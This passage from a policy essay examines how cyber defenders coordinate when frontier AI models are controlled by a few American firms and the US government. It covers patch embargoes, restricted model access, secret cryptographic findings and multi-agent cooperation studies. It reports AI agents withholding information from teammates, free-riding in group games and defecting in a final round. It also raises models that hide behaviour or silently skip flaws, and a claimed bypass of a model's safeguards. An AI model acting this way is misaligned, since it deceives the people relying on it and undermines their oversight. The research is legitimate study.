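Service providers would also lose time to prepare. Cloudflare's rules came out 11 hours before the patches, but the companies had been working on protections before then. With no warning, owners would have had to patch every site before attackers reached it, which most organizations cannot do.

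Releasing patches as soon as they are ready would also mean more frequent updates. Krebs reported in October that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws. An organization that tests updates before installing them can combine its tests if the updates arrive together once a month. If they arrive on twenty different days, it needs up to twenty rounds of testing. A large bank can automate much of this testing, but a town with one part-time technician will probably skip some updates.

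Small projects would also need help. According to Nisimi, copying repairs into released versions is mostly manual work, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Automating it takes skills that many projects lack, and small teams tend to put it off in favor of new features. Paying someone to set up that automation for a hundred widely used projects would probably protect more users than finding another hundred flaws in them, since the repairs already exist.

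Other people could also install patches on behalf of slow members. Hosting companies can do this for their customers, and software makers can turn on automatic updates. OpenAI raised the more controversial possibility that an operator or government might use the flaw itself to get in and patch its own system after losing administrative access. The company also imagined a permanent scan of the whole internet that would either warn site owners or repair their systems. Such a scan could reach the forgotten marketing site that Jardim described, but it would need the owner's permission, which is hard to get when nobody is looking after the site.

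## What if defenders depend on the leader's models?

The PHP repair relied on American companies at nearly every stage, and defenders in other countries benefited without having to ask. But a Danish hospital that wants to search its own systems with a model that strong needs permission from the company that owns it, and the US government can overrule the company. A coalition resisting the leader may therefore get its best tools from the leader.

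### Who gets in

Invitation-only access is the narrowest form. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners by late May. Admission was valuable because the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic planned to add more partners in cooperation with "US and allied governments", which gives those governments some influence over who joins.

The company also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals doing legitimate work use its models without some of the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on September 1 that it would release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Daybreak, which NATO's network agency uses, is open only to defenders whom OpenAI has vetted.

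Such programs favor organizations the company already knows or can easily check. A large bank has security staff and lawyers who can handle an application, while a small utility has to learn that the program exists, apply, and find someone who can use the model. OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidized access lowers the price for such utilities, but someone there still has to act on what the model finds. Applicants also have no say in the rules, which the AI company can change at any time, whereas members of an ISAC can usually influence how it is run.

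### The argument over a head start

In May, Anthropic argued that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. Releasing it without such safeguards would make attacks easy for almost anyone, so the company first gave the model to organizations whose repairs would protect the most people.

Outsiders can gain from this too. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a water utility's systems, 80 of them in widely used products and 20 in the utility's own settings and programs. If the company releases the model to everyone at once, the utility faces all 100 flaws on the first day. If the product makers get the model six months early and fix their 80, and the utility installs the updates, it faces only 20 when the model is released.

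This result depends on the makers finishing the repairs, and by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. It also assumes that no attacker has an equally strong model during those six months. A hostile state with one can look for the utility's other 20 flaws while the utility has no comparable model to find them. Ordinary criminals may also shift their attacks to the utility, because the partners will have fixed their own settings and attackers prefer easier targets. Early access for some can thus reduce the number of flaws everywhere while increasing the share of attacks on those left out.

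The head start also ends when open-weight models catch up, which would take six or seven months by Epoch AI's October estimate. If the company admitted the utility in the third month, the utility would have three or four months to deal with its own 20 flaws. Staged access is therefore easier to justify if the company publishes a schedule for admitting the next group than if the first group stays ahead.

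A defender that is given access to one company's model and builds its work around it may stop training people to manage without it, and would then lose much of its protection if access ended.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

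Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, led to the order. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that such a narrow weakness, which it considered no worse than those of other models on the market, did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

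The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately, without the usual period for public comment. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letters normally concern particular buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

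U.S. law remains unclear on whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and receives a reply, a question discussed in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. If this counts as an export, Washington could require a license for any foreigner's use of an American model. If it doesn't, export controls might apply only to the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run their own copy.

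The government eased its restrictions in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a June 26 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a license. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 18 days after shutting them off.

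Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order had locked out cyber defenders in partner countries. It also undercut the government's own advice. On June 22, while the models were still off, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away. They urged organizations to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defenses, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In four of the five countries, the order would have treated nearly everyone who took that advice as a foreign national.

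The practical damage was probably small. The order covered only two models, so defenders could turn to older or competing ones, and 18 days is about 5% of a year. If the best model finds 30% more flaws than the best open alternative, a defender that lost it for 18 days every year and had no replacement would still find about 24% more flaws over the year than one that used only the alternative.

But that average assumes the interruption comes at random. A government is more likely to cut off access when it has just learned of a dangerous new ability or is quarreling with an ally, which may be when defenders need the model most. A contract would not have helped in June either, because Anthropic could not promise customers that it would disobey the US government.

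### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot see

Washington can also influence what defenders know. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users have to switch to stronger versions or different methods instead of installing a small fix.

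The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public but did not name the affected methods.

The announcement ended a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reconstruct in *The world is not ending*. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on new encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the most sensitive American networks, called for a faster move to those same standards because of a different discovery. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the published research concerns the new standards, while the withheld findings affect methods already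 in use.

The table combines the companies' statement with accounts from YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) and Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The findings of both companies | Soon after the discoveries, before December 2 |
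| Cloudflare | Details it could not share | By December 3 |
| Britain's NCSC | Details through classified American channels | By December 3, exact date not given |
| The public | That some methods in use are affected, but not which | December 2 |

Even Britain, one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, left it to the Americans to explain the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that it was new and valid, but said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were for the NSA.

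There is a good reason for secrecy here, as there was in the PHP case. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and publishing the details would help attackers immediately. Anthropic was open when the danger was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail two attacks that affected no system in use.

However, PHP's maintainers controlled their own embargo and wanted the flaw fixed, whereas the NSA wants American networks to be secure and foreign ones to be readable. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that one never knows whether "it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Soghoian (2026) also asked in a blog post, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses before the companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

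Other organizations could still protect themselves without knowing the details. The NSA's guidance told operators to list the encryption methods in their systems and remove any the government does not approve. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance also pointed them to the post-quantum standards and suggested larger versions of older methods as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Many ordinary users need to do nothing. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic and that devices with automatic updates would receive the improvement.

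Dependence therefore hurts defenders less here than with tools for finding flaws, because anyone can adopt the new standards. The secrecy mainly hurts those who must decide what to replace first. Suppose a bank has ten systems, five using one method and five using another, and can convert five a year. If it knew which method was weak, it could replace all the weak systems in the first year. If it has to guess, it will still have two or three of them on average at the end of that year. Meanwhile, spies can record encrypted messages and read them later, so data that must stay secret for decades is already at risk.

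The companies that know the details plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. Technology companies can usually move faster than public bodies, so their earlier date does not prove that they know of a more urgent danger, but outsiders cannot rule that out.

Outsiders have tried to work out the missing details from hints, with conflicting results. Soghoian writes that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, guessed at the affected method from what the NSA had told operators to remove. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both main methods in today's web encryption were affected, while former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on the same kind of mathematics,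 lost more than 20% of its value. Soghoian fears that panic will push organizations into hurried upgrades that take down important systems.

The NSA is considering security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a first look for itself at any significant discovery, according to a December 6 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when.

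Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that critics say the rules would not work, because they expect clearances to shut foreign employees out of research that some of them began, while laboratories in other countries continue the work. The proposals would also widen the gap between the United States and its allies, since a foreign agency could not count on American companies to report weaknesses in the encryption it uses. Both companies are already changing their models to refuse to help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This hinders criminals, but it may also hinder a government that wants to test its own encryption.

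Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, yet all three paused their AI-powered cryptography research within about two months at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources. A foreign coalition that buys from all three to reduce its dependence is protected against a price increase or a technical failure at one of them, but much less against a decision by the US government.

### Keeping an open model in reserve

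A defender that had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it in June. Such a model also lets a bank search its private code without sending it to another company. The main drawback is that open models lag behind closed ones, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

American politicians disagree with American companies about whether that is acceptable. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. By Raschka's December estimates of general ability, an American utility forced to switch from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would fall about twelve weeks further behind the frontier. A European utility could keep the Chinese model,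 and it needs a fallback more because export controls threaten its access to American models.

The risk depends heavily on what the defender lets the model do. If the model only suggests flaws and other software or a person confirms each one, a false suggestion wastes time but does little harm. A model that deliberately overlooked certain flaws would be harder to catch, though a second model from another country might find some of them. An AI agent with permission to change settings on a live network could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Downloading the model's weights does not remove the risk, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell from the weights whether a model has hidden behavior.

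A fallback model also has to be ready before the defender needs it. Someone must install it, connect it to the organization's systems and practice using it, which is too much for most small organizations to do alone. A national CERT could keep one copy running for hundreds of them, much as computing centers in several countries share the hosting of Apertus. Europe's joint laboratory may eventually supply a stronger model, but the laboratory will not start work until 2027.

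NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance is trying to make open AI more useful for defense. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes it as a significant step toward AI defense that customers can inspect. In August the alliance released guidelines called SAFE and open tools for securing AI agents. These will probably be more useful to companies that already use agents than to a clinic that needs someone to find the flaws in its network.

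The alliance doesn't remove the lag behind the frontier. NVIDIA also has its own reason to support open models, since it sells the chips many people run them on. A foreign defender that gives up American models for open ones would probably still use American chips, whose export Washington also controls. But a ban on chip exports does less immediate harm than a ban on model access, because chips the defender already owns keep working.

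### Asking for wider access

Defenders can also press the leading companies to admit more of them. On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to improve cyber defense. They warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

*100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) describes a call for the leading AI companies to provide responsible access to models, along with money, training and support. The signatories also urged governments to coordinate defense across borders and to fund protection for essential services that lack staff or money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed, so some of the companies calling for wider access also decide who gets it.

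More than 200 companies and organizations had signed the letter by September 1. Smith (2026), in a commentary published that day, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, agreed with the signatories' diagnosis but pointed out that the letter contained no deadlines, sums of money, measurable targets or end date. An AI company could therefore sign it without changing its admission rules. Several signatories also sell the kind of AI defense the letter encourages organizations to adopt. None of the signatories could promise that the Commerce Department would not repeat what it had done in June.

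Smith did find one passage that customers could use, in which the signatories asked security companies to measure their progress by how many organizations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether their fixes work. Smith suggested that customers demand these figures before renewing a contract. They could also ask what the promised help would cost a rural hospital with 200 beds, and how many such hospitals had enrolled. A hundred hospitals negotiating together might get answers that one hospital would have little power to insist on.

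## Does AI make collective defense cheaper to organize?

A hundred rural hospitals that wanted to bargain with an AI company together would first have to find one another and agree on what to ask for. Somebody would have to combine their lists of software and problems into one usable request, check that every hospital paid its share, and stop any of them from taking a private discount and leaving. This work makes up most of the transaction costs of pooled defense, and small members have few staff to do it. AI can now do much of the searching, reading and writing involved, but it can do the same for intruders who want to join a coalition under a false name and for the stronger actor the coalition is defending against.

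### What cheaper bargaining can fix

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people whose interests conflict can often settle the matter themselves, as long as bargaining costs little and the law is clear about who has which rights. For example, a supplier's careless security might cost a bank $50,000 a year in expected losses. The supplier could fix the problem for $20,000 a year but has no reason to, because the bank bears the losses. If the bank pays the supplier $35,000 a year to fix it, each is $15,000 better off. The deal fails if writing and monitoring the contract costs $40,000, because there is only $30,000 to gain, but it goes ahead if that cost falls to $2,000.

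In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI to make many such deals possible. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines everyone having an AI agent that negotiates in a split second according to its owner's wishes. The agents of 10,000 residents could then form a "bargaining coalition in a nanosecond" and name one price for accepting a factory's extra pollution.

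Economists who study digital markets are more guarded. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. But they warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to compare, and leave the net effect on welfare open.

*Scaling Trust* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes AI agents that could set up a private exchange of medical data in seconds. Setting one up now requires lawyers and specialist cryptographers, which only large drug companies can afford. With such agents, a small clinic could afford it too. ARIA is putting nearly £50 million into the tools these agents would need.

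Krier's residents have a reason to join the bargain, because the factory pays only those who take part. But a town that stays out of a coalition can still install the patch that the coalition publishes. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson showed in 2000 why this kind of free-riding undermines Coase's reasoning for public goods. Even if bargaining is free, people first decide whether to take part, and many do better by staying out.

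Suppose ten towns could buy a $100,000 monitoring service whose public warnings would be worth $30,000 to each of them. Four towns are enough to pay for it. If exactly four join, each pays $25,000 for a net gain of $5,000, while the six that don't join gain $30,000 each. Every town would rather be one of the six. If all ten follow the same strategy, and none can do better by changing its own, each joins at most about 13% of the time. The towns then buy the service at most about 3% of the time, although its total value to them is three times its price.

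The towns could prevent free-riding by agreeing that nobody buys the service unless all ten pay. Each would then pay $10,000 and gain $20,000, and a town that refused to pay would gain nothing. If only nine were willing to pay, though, they would still want to buy the service, and the tenth town knows this. ARIA wants agents to be able to make binding commitments that others can verify, which might make the threat not to buy believable. But one town that really could not pay would then leave all ten without the service.

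Easier bargaining therefore helps most with things a seller can withhold, such as the hospitals' discount or access to a model. It helps much less with published patches and warnings, because free riders can use them without joining and so have less reason to join.

### Finding partners, and trusting them

Finding partners is largely a search problem. After the 2022 invasion, Ukrainian offices often asked several companies for the same help. An AI agent could merge such requests and match them to offers. It could also find every hospital that runs a certain device, if the hospitals let it see their records. No one has measured how much this saves in a real coalition, and Ukraine's experience suggests that members need this help mainly at the start.

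AI makes it harder for a group to know who its partners are. Suppose 50 honest organizations and 10 impostors apply to join, and the group's checks admit all the honest ones and one impostor in ten. The group then has one impostor among 51 members. If AI lets the impostors send 1,000 applications, the same checks admit 100 of them, and two-thirds of the members are fake. To get back to one impostor, the group would have to cut its error rate a hundredfold, to one fake application in 1,000.

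Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems, and then hid a back door in it. Other accounts, probably also fake, had pressed the volunteer to accept more help. A Microsoft engineer noticed the back door by chance before it had spread widely. The attacker spent more than two years on this one project, but an AI agent could keep up many such identities at once.

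Forged messages also threaten groups whose members already know one another. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI fakes of senior colleagues. A convincing fake message in the informal chats that Ukrainian defenders relied on in emergencies could trick someone into switching off the wrong system. Members can protect themselves by calling back on a known number or using cryptographic signatures, but both take preparation.

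A reader of Krier's essay commented that some transaction costs are useful because the effort involved shows that a person is serious, and gave the example of job applications, which AI now lets people send in bulk. Similarly, the effort of writing a careful application to a threat-sharing group used to filter out some impostors. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to make identity checks cheaper too, so defenders may catch up.

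The evidence suggests that AI makes it easier to find partners but harder to vet them. Open communities that admit strangers will probably spend more effort on the two tasks combined. Groups such as ISACs, which can verify that an applicant is really a bank, should do better.

### Agreeing on terms

The best evidence that AI can help a group agree comes from politics. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a language model trained to mediate among small groups in Britain discussing divisive issues such as Brexit and immigration. Participants gave their opinions, and the model drafted a statement that the group might endorse. Participants then critiqued the draft, and the model revised it. The experiments had 5,734 participants, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups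 find common ground on polarizing topics*.

Participants rated the model's statements above those of human mediators and preferred its revised versions to its first drafts. The discussions also left groups less divided. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the first drafts weighed majority and minority views in proportion, but the revised ones gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. That could suit an alliance in which every member has a veto, since it has to win over its reluctant members, though it could also produce a weaker agreement.

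These groups wrote statements and nobody had to pay, whereas coalitions usually get stuck on who pays. Krier suggests that each party privately tell the software its lowest acceptable price, and that the software then make one joint offer. That could speed up a sale. But if a town's share of the bill depends on how much it says it values protection, the town can tell its agent to understate that value.

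The other limit is members' time. A mediator can summarize thousands of opinions at once, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This could help a town clerk with an hour a month to spare, although someone still has to check what the representative agreed to. The talks could also get longer if every member sends an agent that can keep proposing amendments indefinitely.

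The evidence suggests that AI modestly reduces this part of the work of organizing collective defense. AI can speed up drafting rules and joint statements, but no experiment has yet shown that it helps members divide a large bill.

### Translating and sorting information

Members describe the same attack in different languages and formats. A language model can read an incident report, extract the addresses and file signatures, identify the attackers' tactics and put everything into the standard STIX format. It could also filter the results for each member, so that a town without a certain firewall doesn't see warnings about it. That would suit the many professionals who prefer short lists.

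The main doubt is whether the models are accurate enough. In 2025, Emanuele Mezzi, Fabio Massacci and Katja Tuma tested three language models on 350 threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident on reports of realistic length. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Project Glasswing gives a more recent test, although its model sorted software flaws instead of warnings. It was good at telling real flaws from false ones but overrated the severity of many. Knowing which flaws to fix first matters more to a member who can fix only a few.

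Automatic feeds can also spread errors faster. One wrong entry can make thousands of members block a harmless site within minutes, whereas a human analyst who misreads an address misleads one organization. The pandemic coalition avoided this by publishing only what several scanners had already flagged, so it published few of its volunteers' findings.

AI cannot sort information that members don't share, and secrecy increases with the stakes, as it did with the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. ARIA hopes that new cryptographic tools will let someone prove a claim without revealing the details. A company might then prove to every government that a weakness exists, but that proof wouldn't help an operator who needs to know which of ten systems to replace.

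AI has almost certainly reduced the work of handling a single report, but it has also made reports easier to produce, and curl's maintainers and others now receive more than they can handle. The evidence suggests that the total work of handling flaw reports has grown as a result. It also suggests that AI reduces the work of handling warnings about attackers, provided that the group limits how many warnings each member receives.

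### Will members' agents do their share?

Contributions are easy to check when software can test them. If a member submits a flaw with an input that crashes the program, the alliance can run the input to confirm it. It can't test a warning that a certain address belongs to a hostile group this way. Members can now use AI to write plausible but worthless findings with almost no effort, which leaves an alliance more exposed if it requires them to share something in return for access.

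Members may also let an AI agent decide whether to share, because warnings have to travel in seconds. The group then needs to know how such agents behave. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a game that resembles a threat-sharing center. Each agent held different information and needed some of what the others held to finish its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

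OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. When the researchers had software answer every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the work. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15% because it withheld information. A small bonus for each truthful answer made models that withheld information share more, and clear step-by-step instructions helped models that struggled to do the work.

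Early experiments suggested that models trained to reason at length cooperated less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked models to contribute to a group project or keep their money. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Google's ordinary model contributed in 100 trials and its reasoning model in 2. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was an exception, contributing in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it. In groups of four that played ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, against 740 for four copies of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them, but the whole group earned less.

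Punishment and rewards did not fully eliminate the difference in cooperation between ordinary and reasoning models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds and let them join a group whose members could reward or fine one another. The ordinary model Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the original human experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. People fined more often than they rewarded, while the most cooperative models hardly fined anyone, so it is unclear how well those models would handle a persistent free-rider.

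Results from 2026 make the reasoning explanation look too simple. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. The newer models nearly always exploited the others, with or without reasoning, and only the old GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. In its game, six players each had 40 units, and if the group failed to collect 120, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Four of the five models contributed about their fair share of 20 however small the risk was, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk.

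The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. Huynh and colleagues gave no personal goal and told the players that the group "must" reach its target. When they instead told each player that only its own cash mattered, most models paid much less in the games without risk. The games also differed, since in the second game it makes sense for a selfish player to pay a fair share if the risk is high. A coalition should therefore worry less about which model a member uses than about what the member has told it to do, which other members usually cannot see.

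One unreliable agent can make a group effort fail. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the Chinese model Qwen3 usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3 agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that contributed more made up the shortfall. A coalition that relies on agents should therefore collect more than it needs.

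The problem gets worse as groups grow. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies for selfish users and for public-spirited ones, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever earned more. The researchers scored the results from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
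|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that can run out | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups. The simulated agents could not talk, sign contracts or identify cheaters, so the experiment shows what happens without the institutions that real coalitions have. It gives no reason to expect that AI agents will make those institutions unnecessary.

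The evidence suggests that AI reduces the work of checking contributions that software can test, such as patches and proven flaws. It also suggests that AI increases the work of checking warnings and other information, because worthless contributions are easier to produce and members now also have to check one another's agents.

### Enforcing promises

Tewolde and colleagues also compared ways of making selfish models cooperate. The table gives the average result in the four games, where 0% means everyone exploits the others and 100% means everyone cooperates.

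| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behavior | 23% to 32% |
| The same partners for many rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for everyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments between players | 80% |

One of the games shows why contracts work. Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under a contract, a player who alone refuses must give the other 1.5 points. If its partner cooperates, a player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1.5 for refusing. If its partner refuses, it gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for refusing. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models had to propose such contracts themselves and vote on them. When the researchers simulated users switching to more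 successful models, cooperation rose above 90%.

In that experiment, the software carried out every contract automatically, so nobody could sign and then refuse to pay. Real coalitions lack this automatic enforcement. Krier accepts that courts must still enforce agents' agreements, and that no one can enforce a contract against the government. Foreign users of Anthropic's models ran into the second limit in June 2026.

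ARIA's program tries to supply some of the missing enforcement through cryptography and secure hardware. For example, an agent might prove that it had deleted a member's data after analyzing it, which could reassure a company worried about leaks. ARIA says agents cannot yet coordinate securely when the stakes are high and the parties do not trust one another. Its test arena, where agents will run small businesses and trade with one another, should open in early 2027.

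Automatic enforcement suits promises about money and data, which a computer can hold and release, but not NATO's most important promises, because no program can compel an ally to send its best specialists during an attack or judge whether it sent enough. The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI makes enforcement easier. Contracts work very well in the laboratory, but none of the experiments tested whether AI makes them easier to enforce elsewhere.

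### Does the leader gain more?

A leader can use the same tools, and it has fewer parties to coordinate. The cryptographer Wei Dai has made this argument in several forms. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Merging avoids some of the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts that come with trade, but it creates more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own aims. Two AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could build a third AI to pursue both their goals.

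*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that companies stop growing at some point because people become harder to coordinate as their number rises. If copies of one AI, all loyal to the chief executive, did the work, almost all of that difficulty would disappear and companies could become far larger. A country could put its whole economy under one AI and outcompete countries that refused to.

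Whether the weaker side falls behind depends on how much each side wastes now. Suppose the leader loses 30% of its resources to internal friction and a coalition loses 50%. If AI removes all of the leader's losses, the leader becomes about 43% more effective. The coalition keeps pace if its losses fall to about 29%. Coalitions have more waste, so AI could in principle help them more, but they would have to remove that waste across organizations with separate budgets, laws and voters.

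One reply to Dai is that coordination will improve gradually, since today's AIs cannot merge. Yadav and colleagues' results support this. They tested ten copies of one model with a shared goal, which is close to what Dai describes, and copies of o3 still withheld information from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, so this weakness may be temporary, and a leader can train its own models to cooperate.

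Another reply is that economies of scale do not favor one country if many have similar AI, because each can organize itself in the same way. Extreme concentration would also require a large gap in capability. This is somewhat reassuring if defenders can get models nearly as good as the leader's, but less so if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

The coordination Dai describes could even help the weaker side. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs with different owners could combine their goals and act as one. If the agents of a coalition's members did this, the coalition would be as unified as the stronger actor without having a single ruler. Critics doubt that this would be easy, because the AIs would still have to bargain over how much weight each side's goals received. An AI that can copy itself anywhere might also be harder to punish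 for breaking a deal than a person or a company.

Coalitions can already act with some of the leader's unity on narrow tasks. If a national CERT runs one set of AI agents for 500 towns, the agents don't need to negotiate with one another, and no town needs to vet the other 499. The towns still have to agree on who pays and who may give the agents orders. Fifteen American states settled the question of payment by buying MS-ISAC memberships for their local governments.
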